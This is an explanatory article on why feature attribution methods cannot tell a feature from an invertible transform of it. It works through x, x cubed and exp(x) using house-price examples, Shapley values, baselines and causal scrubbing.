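# Why explanation methods cannot tell a feature from an invertible function of it: x, x cubed and exp(x)

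## Features, invertible functions and attribution scores

Feature attribution methods explain the outputs of machine learning models. For example, if a bank uses a model to score loan applications, a rejected applicant may want to know what counted against them. An attribution method gives each item on the application form a number, and a large number means that item contributed a lot to the score. People read these results to mean "the model uses income" or "the model uses age".

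Anyone who knows x can compute x cubed and exp(x), and can recover x from either one. So if one analyst describes a model as using x, another can describe it equally well as using x cubed. How much this matters depends on how we define "uses".

### Models and features

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, puts no restriction on how the function computes that number. It may be a deep neural network, a collection of decision trees or a line of arithmetic.

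A feature is a quantity that someone can compute from the input, such as one column of a data table or a function of that column. If the living area of a house in square feet is a feature, so are the area in square metres, the logarithm of the area and the cube of the area.

The example uses three houses from UBC MDS's *Tabular Data and Terminology*, teaching slides from a data science course at the University of British Columbia.

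| House | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Living area (sq ft) | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | 1,180 | 425,000 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 740 | 230,500 |
| C | 4 | 2.75 | 2,610 | 372,000 |

Each row is one example, the price is the target that a model should predict, and the remaining columns are features. Suppose the model is this invented formula:

predicted price = 200,000 + 100 × living area + 20,000 × bathrooms

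The model predicts 338,000 for house A, 294,000 for B and 516,000 for C. The prediction for C is far too high, but that doesn't matter here because an explanation of a model is about what the model computes, whether or not the result is accurate.

### Dependence

A model depends on a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can receive different outputs. If house A gets a second bathroom and nothing else changes, its predicted price rises from 338,000 to 358,000, so the formula depends on bathrooms. If it gets a fourth bedroom instead, the prediction stays at 338,000. An extra bedroom would not change the prediction for any other house either, because bedrooms do not appear in the formula.

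Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define exactly when a model does not depend on a feature anywhere. They consider every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature, and require the upper limit of the gaps between the two outputs to be zero.

This definition does not refer to how common the inputs are. In the table above, the houses with more bedrooms also have more living area, so someone who saw only the bedroom column could put the three predictions in the right order. Raskutti and colleagues treat this kind of statistical association as a separate notion of relevance, and the formula is still independent of bedrooms despite it.

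Dependence is also a property of the whole function, not of its slope at one point. The function x cubed has zero slope at x = 0, yet any change in x changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues use a separate pointwise notion for a zero slope. It is weaker because a model without dependence has zero slope everywhere, but a zero slope at one input does not rule out dependence.

The practical test of whether a model depends on a feature is to change that feature in one row of a table and compare the predictions before and after. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) does this with a row of the Boston housing data, a standard practice dataset. It raises the average number of rooms from 6.54 to 7.54, holds the other twelve features fixed and subtracts the old prediction from the new one. A nonzero difference shows that the model depends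 on the number of rooms, but a difference of zero doesn't rule this out, since the feature may still matter for another house or a different step size.

Editing one cell may produce a row that describes a house unlike any in the training data, and Scholbeck and colleagues warn that models behave unreliably on such inputs. This problem is worst when a table has both x and x cubed as columns, because changing only one of them produces a row that cannot occur in real data.

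### Attribution scores and baselines

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in a model's output. Sarpong and Commey put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" For a loan model, the attribution scores might show how much income, debts and age each moved the model's output for one applicant.

Many methods need a baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which the method compares the input being explained. This is partly because a model needs a value in every column, so an analyst who wants to know what happens without a feature has to put something in its place. In one common approach, an absent feature takes its value from the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) examines this approach in detail.

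The scores for the house-price formula are easy to work out by hand because each feature contributes its own term. The scores for house C against three baselines are as follows.

| Baseline | Gap to explain ($) | Living area | Bathrooms | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House B | 222,000 | 187,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| House A | 178,000 | 143,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| All zeros | 316,000 | 261,000 | 55,000 | 0 |

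The gap is the prediction for C minus the prediction for the baseline, and the scores in every row add up to it. Most of the methods that Sarpong and Commey survey are designed to have this property. The score for living area changes by more than 100,000 dollars between the second and third rows, although the model and house C stay the same. A baseline of zeros is common, but here it describes a house with no living area. Other common choices are the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, or a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

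When features multiply instead of adding, their scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that returns the product of two features and explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1) with integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from baseline to input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, but the first divides the credit for raising both features together and the second concerns a change in only one of them, so a score is incomplete without its baseline.

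### Bijections and a table of four values

An invertible function, or bijection, sends different inputs to different outputs and reaches every value in its target set, so a second function can undo it. For example, Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32, and converted back by subtracting 32 and then dividing by 1.8.

Cubing and the exponential function exp(x), which raises 2.718... to the power x, are less familiar as changes of unit but work the same way. Let x take four values.

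| x | x cubed | exp(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.368 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.389 |

Any one column is enough to rebuild the other two. In the bottom row, the cube root of 8 and the natural logarithm of 7.389 are both 2. Taking the cube root and then the exponential converts the second column to the third, so 8 becomes 2 and then 7.389. Taking the logarithm and then cubing converts the third column back to the second. The same steps work in every row, so a person with only one column can still tell which row is which.

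The spacing between values differs across the columns. Going down the table, x rises in steps of 1, x cubed in steps of 1, 1 and 7, and exp(x) in steps of roughly 0.63, 1.72 and 4.67. A method whose result depends on step size can therefore give different results for the three columns, even though they carry the same information.

Squaring is not invertible on the set {−1, 0, 1, 2}, because −1 and 1 both have the square 1. If a model returns 10 at x = −1 and 30 at x = 1, no function of x squared can reproduce its outputs. Without the −1, squaring is invertible, since the square root recovers 0, 1 and 2 from their squares. The same holds for all non-negative numbers. Whether squaring is invertible therefore depends on which inputs are possible.

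The exponential function is invertible when its target set is the positive numbers, because it maps the real numbers one-to-one onto that set. The restriction to positive values affects baselines. The baseline x = 0 appears as 0 in the x and x cubed columns but as 1 in the exp(x) column, where a 0 would correspond to no real x.

A bijection need not be smooth or preserve the order of values. There are 24 ways to pair the four values of x with the four values of x cubed, and each is a bijection, including those that scramble the order.

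A standard requirement in attribution research is that a feature's score should not depend on its unit or zero point. Sundararajan and Najmi list this among the desirable properties of a method, and give temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit as an example. The requirement covers only multiplying a feature by a constant and adding a constant. It doesn't cover cubing or exponentiation, which stretch some parts of the scale more than others. A method can therefore satisfy the requirement and still give x and x cubed different scores.

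### Three questions about "the model uses F"

Someone who says that a model uses a feature F may be answering any of three questions: whether the output depends on F, how much of the output is due to F, or in what form the model uses F. Ordinary speech and much technical writing don't distinguish between these questions. Raskutti and colleagues similarly complain that "importance" is used for statistical association, predictive value, dependence and causal effect.

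The output either depends on F or does not, and the definition of dependence determines which. According to Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, every attribution method should preserve this split between features that contribute and features that do not, while the size of a contribution varies with the task.

In one of their examples, the output is X1 + αX2, where α is a fixed number and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output depends on X2 whenever α is not zero. But once X1 is known, the remaining variance is α²/3. For α = 0.1, this is about 0.003, or one hundredth of the variance from X1. An analyst who tolerates an error of that size can drop X2 and say that X1 alone is responsible.

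The opposite mismatch also occurs, and it is more troubling. Sundararajan and Najmi give a model that returns y squared and never uses its other feature, x. In their data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, apart from one very rare case where both equal 5. They explain that case with a version of the Shapley value, a score that averages a feature's added contribution over all orders of revealing the features. This version fills in missing features from the data rows that match the known ones. The output exceeds its average by about 22.5, and x receives half of that because learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5 too. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received nonzero scores. Filling in missing features from a fixed baseline correctly gave those seven a score of zero.

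The form in which F enters is the shape of its relationship with the output, meaning whether the output rises or falls with F and whether it does so in a straight line or a curve. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates methods that show the relationship between inputs and outputs from methods that rank features by importance. The choice of column also affects shape most. If a model returns 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the four values of x in the table, the outputs lie on a straight line when plotted against x, and on a flattening curve when plotted against x cubed or exp(x). They fall when plotted against exp(−x), which is also a bijection.

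In the cases that follow, swapping x for x cubed or exp(x) affects the answers to the three questions differently. It never changes whether the output depends on the feature. It changes how much credit the feature gets from some methods but not from others. For example, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves that one variance-based score does not change. The form changes with nearly every swap, and the model's outputs alone give no reason to prefer one form over another.

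## One model written in x, x cubed and exp(x)

A model with one input returns the cube of x. If the data table has a column for x, the model's formula is f(x) = x³. If the column holds u = x³ instead, the model returns its input unchanged, so the formula is g(u) = u. If the column holds v = exp(x), the model takes the natural logarithm to recover x and then cubes it, so the formula is h(v) = (ln v)³.

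| x | f(x) = x³ | u = x³ | g(u) = u | v = exp(x) | h(v) = (ln v)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.368 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.389 | 8 |

The three formulas agree in every row, and they would agree for any other value of x. At x = 0.5, for instance, u is 0.125 and v is 1.649, and all three formulas return 0.125.

### The general form

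The same construction works for any model and any bijection. Let t be the bijection and t⁻¹ the function that undoes it. Define a new formula f′ that first applies t⁻¹ and then f, so that f′(z) = f(t⁻¹(z)). Feeding t(x) into the new formula gives

f′(t(x)) = f(t⁻¹(t(x))) = f(x),

because t⁻¹ and t cancel. Mathematicians write this as f′ = f ∘ t⁻¹, the composition of f with the inverse of t. When t is cubing, t⁻¹ is the cube root, and f′ cubes a cube root, which leaves u. When t is the exponential function, f′ is h.

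The argument does not depend on f being a cube. If the earlier house-price formula uses L, the logarithm of living area, as its column, it becomes 200,000 + 100 × exp(L) + 20,000 × bathrooms. For House A, L = 7.073, so exp(L) is 1,180 square feet and the prediction is still 338,000.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* gives this construction for a model with many features, each with its own bijection. It also gives the example of the model 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. The model can therefore be written as a multiple of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, and the paper treats the two readings as equally good. The triple of x, x cubed and exp(x) illustrates the same point with nonlinear functions.

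### How a feature groups inputs

For a bijection t, t(a) equals t(b) exactly when a equals b, because applying t⁻¹ to the outputs recovers the inputs. In a table with columns x, u = x³ and v = exp(x), the rows with x = 2 are therefore the same rows that have u = 8, and the same rows that have v ≈ 7.389. Grouping the rows by any of the three columns gives the same groups, with only the labels changed.

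Some explanation methods use only these groups. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a paper on logic-based explanations of classifiers, treats two inputs as equivalent with respect to a set of features when they have the same value on every feature in the set. Replacing x with x cubed does not change which inputs are equivalent.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, a test of this kind for claims about the inside of a neural network. An analyst first claims that part of the network represents a feature of the input. The test then replaces that part's activation (the numbers it computes) with its activation on another randomly chosen input that has the same value of the feature. If the claim is right, the network should perform as well as before. Their paper, *Causal Scrubbing*, acknowledges that the test checks only whether the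 part and the feature divide inputs into the same classes, which is weaker than the claim itself. The test cannot distinguish two features that divide the data into the same classes.

Suppose the cube model's four inputs are equally common and the correct answer is x³, so the model starts with no error. If the claim is that the model uses x, the test can only replace each input with itself, and the error stays at zero. The claims for x cubed and exp(x) allow the same replacements, so they get the same result. If the claim is that the model uses x squared, −1 and 1 are in the same group, because both have the square 1. Half the time, each of them gets the other's output, which is off by 2. The average squared error over the four inputs rises from 0 to 1, and the test rejects the claim.

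There are 15 ways to sort four values into groups, and only one keeps all four apart. The cube model requires that grouping because its four outputs are all different. A test based on groups can therefore rule out features with any of the other 14 groupings, but it can't distinguish between x, x cubed and exp(x).

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* evaluates the method on small programs with known workings. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the paper tests 24 hypotheses about it, one for each possible order. Exchanging the first two digits did not raise the error, because their sum is the same either way. Other exchanges did raise it, because the sum of the first and second digits, for example, groups inputs differently from the sum of the first and third.

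### The case for calling all three correct

A full description of the model has two parts, a feature and a formula that computes the output from it. One description uses the feature x and the formula x³. Another uses the feature v = exp(x) and the formula (ln v)³. The composition argument proves that the two descriptions give the same correct output for every input. Experiments that change the feature's value can't distinguish them either, because setting x to 5 also sets exp(x) to about 148.4, and both formulas return 125. Any evidence from running the model therefore supports both descriptions equally. If a correct description is one that predicts the output for every input, both are correct.

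People readily accept this in familiar cases. Suppose a warehouse stores cube-shaped crates and charges one dollar per cubic metre, so a crate with 2-metre sides costs 8 dollars. One clerk says the price depends on the crate's side length, and another says it depends on the volume. Both are correct, and the customer can check either explanation against the price list.

Some interpretability researchers follow a similar rule. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lets an analyst replace the function under study with any other function that gives the same output on every input, and then explain the replacement.

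*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* makes a related point with a toy image classifier that sorts objects into red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs. The classifier can be described equally well as using two features, colour and shape, or four, one for each type of object. Colour and shape together determine the type, and the type determines both, so the mapping between the two descriptions is also a bijection. The essay recommends choosing whichever description suits the purpose. The two-feature description is closer to the variables a programmer would write, while the four-feature description is convenient for testing the classifier case by case.

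The weakest premise is that a description of a model only has to match its outputs. One program can compute x cubed as x · x · x, while another computes exp(x), takes the logarithm and cubes the result. Their outputs are identical apart from rounding, but you can see from the code that only the second computes exp(x). *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* makes the same distinction with Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

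The difference is real for someone who studies the steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition under which a valid mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities inside the model and trace a continuous causal chain from cause to effect. The exp(x) description of the first program does neither. The definition also requires testable predictions, and all three descriptions predict the outputs equally well.

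A model's steps are also harder to establish than its outputs. The essay on features describes three successive explanations of one layer in a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The first was that the layer multiplies certain sines and cosines. This matched the layer's outputs well in a check of every possible input, but left open how the layer multiplies. The second was the author's guess that the layer approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and takes the difference, which is xy. Later work found that it approximates a trigonometric integral instead.

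So the case for calling all three correct is strong when the claim is about which function the model computes, but it doesn't extend to how the model computes that function. People have four further reasons to resist it even when the claim is only about which function is computed.

### The formula is simplest in x cubed

With x cubed as the feature u, the formula is just "return u". Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, so x cubed looks like the feature the model really uses.

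But the x cubed description only moves the cube from the formula into the feature. Someone with a column of x still has to cube it before returning the result, so the work is the same. The shortest description depends on which column the reader starts with.

Without a limit, the preference also leads to absurd explanations. Any model's output is itself a quantity computed from the input, so it counts as a feature, and the model's formula in terms of that feature is always "return it". By this reasoning, the house-price formula uses only the predicted price, and the explanation no longer mentions living area or bathrooms.

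Gradient-boosted trees are a real type of model that a change of variables can make much simpler. Such a model consists of many decision trees. Each tree sends an input to one of its end points, or leaves, and each leaf holds a number. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) notes that the output is highly non-linear in the input features but a plain sum of the leaf values. This makes it easy to explain why two loan applicants got different scores, because any tree in which they reach the same leaf adds the same amount to both. In 2,060 comparisons, the leaf values from the other trees reproduced the difference in scores to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The map from inputs to leaf values is not invertible, because many inputs can reach the same leaves, but the sum is still much simpler than any formula in the original columns. It has no term for income, yet it would be odd to conclude from this that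 the model doesn't use income.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines simplicity relative to a reader. Each reader has a set of transformations they find tractable, and the interpretable functions are those that these transformations leave unchanged. One such transformation replaces a function's value at each point with the average of its values a distance δ to either side. This leaves only linear functions unchanged.

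For the cube model, averaging the formula's values at x + δ and x − δ gives x³ + 3xδ² instead of x³. At x = 2 with δ = 1, the average of 27 and 1 is 14, but the model returns 8, so the formula in x fails the test. The formula in u = x³ passes at every point, because the average of u + δ and u − δ is u. Whether the model is interpretable to the same reader therefore depends on whether it is written in x or in u.

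Simplicity is still a good reason to describe the model in terms of x cubed for readers who find linear relationships easiest to understand. The model is easier to work with in that form, but the descriptions in terms of x and exp(x) are also true.

### The three names suggest different behaviour

Suppose three people know that the model returns 1 at x = 1 and 8 at x = 2, but haven't been told its formula. One hears that the model uses x, another that it uses x cubed, and the third that it uses exp(x). If each assumes that the output is a linear function of the feature they heard about, they will make the following predictions.

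| x | Model's output | Line in x | Line in x cubed | Line in exp(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −13 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 15 | 27 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 22 | 64 | 78.8 |

The line in exp(x) is almost right at x = 3, but only by coincidence, and it is nearly 15 too high at x = 4. The person who heard "x" is wrong in all four rows. It seems strange to call the three statements equally correct when they lead people to expect such different things.

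Each person's expectation comes from assuming a straight line, which is false for two of the three features. With the formulas included, all three descriptions give 64 at x = 4. This is a good argument for reporting a feature with its formula, or at least with the shape of the relationship, but it does not show that any one of the features is wrong.

The phrase "increase the feature by one" causes a similar confusion. Starting from x = 1, adding one to x raises the output from 1 to 8, while adding one to x cubed raises it from 1 to 2. These are different changes to the input, so their different effects don't contradict each other.

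A more serious version of this objection concerns untested inputs. The function x³ + (x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2) has the same outputs as x³ at all four values in the table, because the added term is zero there, but at x = 3 it returns 51 instead of 27. An analyst who has checked an explanation only on those four values can't tell which function the model computes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that algorithms with identical results on a test set may behave very differently on other data, and that an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious algorithm that fits it. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* likewise says that an algorithm built on features other than the network's own should generalise differently from the network.

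But this problem is about telling one function from another, and it arises in every column because the rival function can also be written with x, x cubed or exp(x) as its feature. Testing the model at x = 3 would reveal which function it computes there, but choosing the right column would not.

### Invertibility can fail in practice

A function that is invertible in exact arithmetic may not be invertible in computer arithmetic. The exponential of house B's living area, exp(740), has 322 digits before the decimal point, but the largest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can store has 309. Software would therefore record exp(740) as infinity, and it would do the same for houses A and C, which are larger. A model would then receive the same value for all three houses. If the table gives living area in thousands of square feet, the exponentials for A, B and C are 3.25, 2.10 and 13.60, so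 the three values stay distinct.

At the other end of the scale, a table with three decimal places rounds both exp(−8) and exp(−9) to 0.000, although it can show −8 and −9 exactly.

If one noisy sensor measures x and another measures exp(x), they provide different information, so their readings are not re-expressions of each other. Suppose a sensor measures exp(x) with an error of up to 0.1. The value of x calculated from its reading will be between 1.99 and 2.01 when the true value is 2, but between −1.32 and −0.76 when the true value is −1. A sensor that measures x directly with an error of up to 0.1 would be more accurate at −1 and less accurate at 2.

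Whether a function is invertible also depends on the range of the data. If squaring is invertible on this year's data, a single negative value in next year's data could make it non-invertible.

Some recodings are meant to discard information. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept fixed a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people in the sample, depending on the bands. An invertible recoding would have changed no predictions if its inverse had been built into the model.

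The argument for equal correctness no longer applies in these cases, because once two different inputs share a value in the new column, the old and new descriptions can disagree about an output. Running the model then shows which is right. An analyst can check whether a recoding is invertible by looking for rows that differ in the old column but match in the new one.

Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing only allows swaps between inputs with exactly equal feature values, and that an analyst might want to allow approximately equal values for a continuous feature. Suppose a looser test treats values within 0.7 of each other as equal. No two of the four values of x are that close, and neither are any two values of x cubed. But exp(−1) and exp(0) differ by only 0.63, so the test would swap the inputs −1 and 0 under the exp(x) description and find an error. It would therefore score x above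 exp(x), even though both carry the same information.

The preference comes from using 0.7 as the tolerance in both columns. If the analyst converts the tolerance along with the feature, so that two values of exp(x) count as close when their logarithms are close, both columns give the same result. A test that relies on closeness needs a scale, and the analyst has to justify that scale separately.

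### A scrambled code also qualifies

We can assign each value of x an arbitrary code number: 3 for −1, 1 for 0, 4 for 1 and 2 for 2. The code is a bijection, so we can write the model as a function of the code. The formula is a lookup table that returns −1 for code 3, 0 for code 1, 1 for code 4 and 8 for code 2. Anyone who accepts exp(x) as the feature because its formula predicts every output must also accept the code, because the lookup table predicts every output too.

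Encrypting the income column is the extreme case of applying an invertible function. The encrypted values look like random characters to anyone without the key, but they still determine the original incomes. The argument therefore implies that "the model uses encrypted income" is as correct as "the model uses income", and many people would take this as proof that the argument is flawed.

Researchers who encounter this consequence in their own work tend to accept it. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas describes it as fairly well known that a complicated invertible transformation can make a network's internal features unintelligible without changing what the network does. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that the method's rule lets an analyst replace any function with a lookup table. It explains that the method only checks whether an explanation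 is faithful to the model and was never meant to guarantee an enlightening one.

The best reply to the objection is that the code does contain the information the model needs, and the claim that the output depends on it is true. The code is not readable, but an analyst who wants readability can add that as an explicit requirement.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks store features, sorts claims about features into six levels according to the evidence they need. At the first level, the claim is only that a network's internal state contains some information about the feature. At the second, the claim is that a decoder, a function that reads the feature off the internal state, recovers it almost perfectly, and the class of decoders must be specified.

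The same idea works for the four-row table. If only straight-line decoders are permitted, the best line from x cubed accounts for all of the variation in the output, and the best line from the scrambled code accounts for 3.6% of it. If lookup tables are also permitted, x cubed and the code each account for all of it. An analyst who permits only straight lines can reject the code, but must also reject x, since no straight line in x gives the cube exactly.

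Another possible requirement is that the new column keep the order of the old one. This excludes the scrambled code and allows x cubed and exp(x). It also excludes exp(−x), and it would prevent anyone from replacing a car's speed with its travel time over a fixed distance, which is a sensible feature. Order can matter for software too. *MCIR* (2026) proves that its feature score, which measures shared information, is unchanged under essentially any bijection of the variables. The paper separately describes the estimator that computes the score from data as invariant under monotone changes, which include cubing and exponentiation but not the scrambled code.

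Each of these rules is reasonable for some purpose, but none follows from the model's outputs, which are the same whichever rule the analyst adopts.

The argument covers only invertible functions of x. It excludes features that merge values of x, such as x squared or x rounded to the nearest ten. It also excludes features with too much detail. The row number in a table predicts every output, since one can look up the row, but it is not a bijection of x if two rows share the same x. The essay on features mentions a description of this type, in which the toy classifier has one feature for each of twenty images. Causal scrubbing does not rule out such features, because there is nothing to swap when every input has a different feature value.

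### Fixed models and retrained models

Re-expressing a feature changes the column and the formula together, so the model stays the same. Retraining on a new column is different because the training procedure picks a new formula from the kinds it can produce.

The simplest training procedure is least squares, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The table shows the results of fitting y = x³ on the four points, once for each column. R squared is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for.

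| Column | Fitted line | R squared | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 + 2.8x | 0.784 | 9 |
| u = x³ | u | 1 | 27 |
| v = exp(x) | −1.66 + 1.28v | 0.982 | 24 |

For the first row, the squared distances of the four outputs from their mean of 2 add up to 50. The line predicts −2.2, 0.6, 3.4 and 6.2, and its squared errors add up to 10.8. R² is therefore 1 − 10.8/50 = 0.784.

The rows describe three different models, as the last column shows. The three columns contain the same information, but a straight line can make full use of it only when the input is x cubed. Rewriting the first model in terms of u = x cubed gives 0.6 + 2.8∛u, which has the same four predictions, the same R squared of 0.784 and the same prediction of 9 at x = 3. An analyst who finds that x cubed gives a better fit has therefore learned which input suits a straight line on this data, but not whether the original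 model used x or x cubed.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) draw the same distinction in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. They point out that training on transformed data generally gives a different predictor, and they restrict their invariance result to a fixed model rewritten in new variables. They also require each transformation to be a diffeomorphism, a bijection that is smooth in both directions. The exponential function meets this requirement. Cubing fails it only at zero, where the cube root is infinitely steep, but the composition argument works for any bijection.

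Decision trees are less sensitive than straight lines to whether the feature is x or x cubed, because they only compare it with a threshold, and x > 1.5 is the same condition as x³ > 3.375. Retraining can still change a tree's predictions, because many programs place the threshold halfway between neighbouring training values. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the threshold is 1.5 in the x column. In the x cubed column it is 4.5, halfway between 1 and 8, which corresponds to x of about 1.65. Two trees that separate all four training points, one trained on x and the other on x cubed, give the same predictions on those points, but for a new input of x = 1.6 the first returns 8 and the second returns 1.

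An analyst who compares explanations before and after retraining may therefore be comparing two models. Patel avoided this by training the income model once and checking afterwards that none of its parameters had changed. Patel stresses that a frozen model can still receive a different input. If someone feeds the x cubed column into the frozen cube model without first taking the cube root, the model receives 8 for the row with x = 2 and returns 512.

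## Shapley values: scores that stay the same

Re-expressing x as exp(x) leaves every prediction the same. Scores based on Shapley values usually stay the same too, and the proof is a few lines long.

### The formula

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. In attribution, the features are the members. The formula needs a value function v, which gives a number v(S) to every subset S of the features. With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

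φ_j = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that leave out j. The term in square brackets is the value that j adds to S. The formula averages these added values over subsets of equal size, then averages the results over the d possible sizes. Averaging the value that j adds over all orders of revealing the features gives the same number.

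For two features x and w, the formula reduces to

φ_x = ½ [v({x}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({x, w}) − v({w})].

Half the weight goes to what x adds on its own, and half to what it adds once w is known.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies the four conditions listed in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. The scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. Two features that add equal value to every subset get equal scores. A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets a score of zero. When two value functions are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two functions.

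### The value of a subset

The conditions leave open what a subset is worth, so one model can have several kinds of Shapley value. Most start from the average output over all inputs that match the known features, written

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose the analyst is explaining house C, which has 2.75 bathrooms. If S contains only the number of bathrooms, the average covers all houses with 2.75 bathrooms. If S is empty, the average covers all houses. If S contains every feature, the average is the model's output for house C.

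Using this average as v(S) gives local scores, which explain one prediction and add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* instead uses the variance of this average as the known features vary, v(S) = var(E[f(X) | X_S]). The resulting scores describe the model over the whole data set and add up to the variance of its output.

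### The proof

Let Z be the re-expressed input, so that each Z_j = t_j(X_j) for some bijection t_j, and let f′ be the model with the inverses built in. Then f′(Z) = f(X) in every row. Because the t_j are bijections, the rows in which Z_S equals t_S(x_S) are also exactly the rows in which X_S equals x_S. Therefore

E[f′(Z) | Z_S = t_S(x_S)] = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

since both sides average the same outputs over the same rows. Every subset keeps its value. The Shapley formula uses nothing except these values, so every score stays the same, including the scores of features that nobody re-expressed.

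The proof requires t to be invertible, but not smooth or increasing. The scrambled code 3, 1, 4, 2 therefore gets the same score as x, and an encrypted income column gets the same score as the unencrypted one. The proof doesn't cover recodings that merge values, such as grouping ages into bands, because they change which rows match.

With a continuous feature, every row may have a different value, so the average becomes an integral over a probability density. Amoukou and colleagues prove that local scores are invariant in this setting. Stretching a scale lowers the density and widens each slice of the integral by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. They require smooth transformations for this argument. Their paper is about tree-based models, but the result holds for any model.

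### An example with two features

Suppose the cube model gets a second feature w, so that f = x³ + w. The feature x is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2, and w is equally likely to be 0 or 10, independently of x. The table gives the value of each subset of features. The middle column is for explaining the input x = 2, w = 10.

| Known features | Average output at x = 2, w = 10 | Variance of the average output |
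|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 |
| x | 13 | 12.5 |
| w | 12 | 25 |
| x and w | 18 | 37.5 |

The local score of x is ½(13 − 7) + ½(18 − 12) = 6, which equals x's own term, 8, minus that term's average, 2. The local score of w is 5, so the two scores add up to 11, the difference between the output and its average.

The variance shares are 12.5 for x and 25 for w. The 12.5 is the variance of the four cubes.

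The model is u + w when the feature is u = x³, and (ln v)³ + w when it is v = exp(x). Someone who knows that u = 8, or that v = 7.389, still expects an output of 8 + 5 = 13. The whole table stays the same, so the scores are still 6 and 12.5.

The invariance doesn't depend on the model being a sum. If the model is instead the product f = x³ × w, knowing x alone explains a variance of 312.5, knowing w alone explains 100, and knowing both explains 725. The Shapley shares are 468.75 for x and 256.25 for w in all three columns.

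### Filling in hidden features from background rows

Data sets often contain few or no rows that match the known features. Many programs therefore use a set of background rows as the baseline, fill in the hidden features from each of them, and average the outputs. This is a different value function, because it can combine values that never occur together in the data.

The proof still works if the analyst re-expresses the background rows too. Each filled-in row in the new columns is then the re-expression of the matching row in the old ones, so the model returns the same output. For example, if the analyst hides x in the input x = 2, w = 10 and fills it in from a background row with x = 1, the model returns 1 + 10 = 11. In the exp(x) column the background value is 2.718, and the output is again 11. If the analyst leaves a 1 in the exp(x) column by mistake, that corresponds to x = 0, and the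 model returns 10. Filling in a column's mean can also change the output, because the mean of exp(x) is not the exponential of the mean of x.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, state the invariance for both ways of handling hidden features. They introduce SAGE, which uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. The value of a subset is the drop in average error when the model goes from knowing no features to knowing that subset. Their example is a model of gene activity, whose SAGE scores are the same whether it uses gene counts or their logarithms. (The counts must be positive, since zero has no logarithm.)

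SAGE scores depend on the correct answers as well as on the model. If the correct answer in the example is x³ + w and the error is squared, the SAGE scores equal the variance shares, 12.5 for x and 25 for w. If the correct answer is w alone, the x³ term only makes the predictions worse. The score of x is then −12.5 and that of w is still 25, and re-expressing x changes neither score.

### Two linked columns in one table

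*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* also proves that two columns of a table get equal scores if each determines the other. Adding either one to a subset of the other columns makes the same information available, so both add the same value. The condition on equal additions then gives them equal scores.

This determines the scores for the paper's model 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. Each input gets exactly half the credit, even though the model's slope in x₁ is a million times its slope in x₂ and x₁ varies a million times as much.

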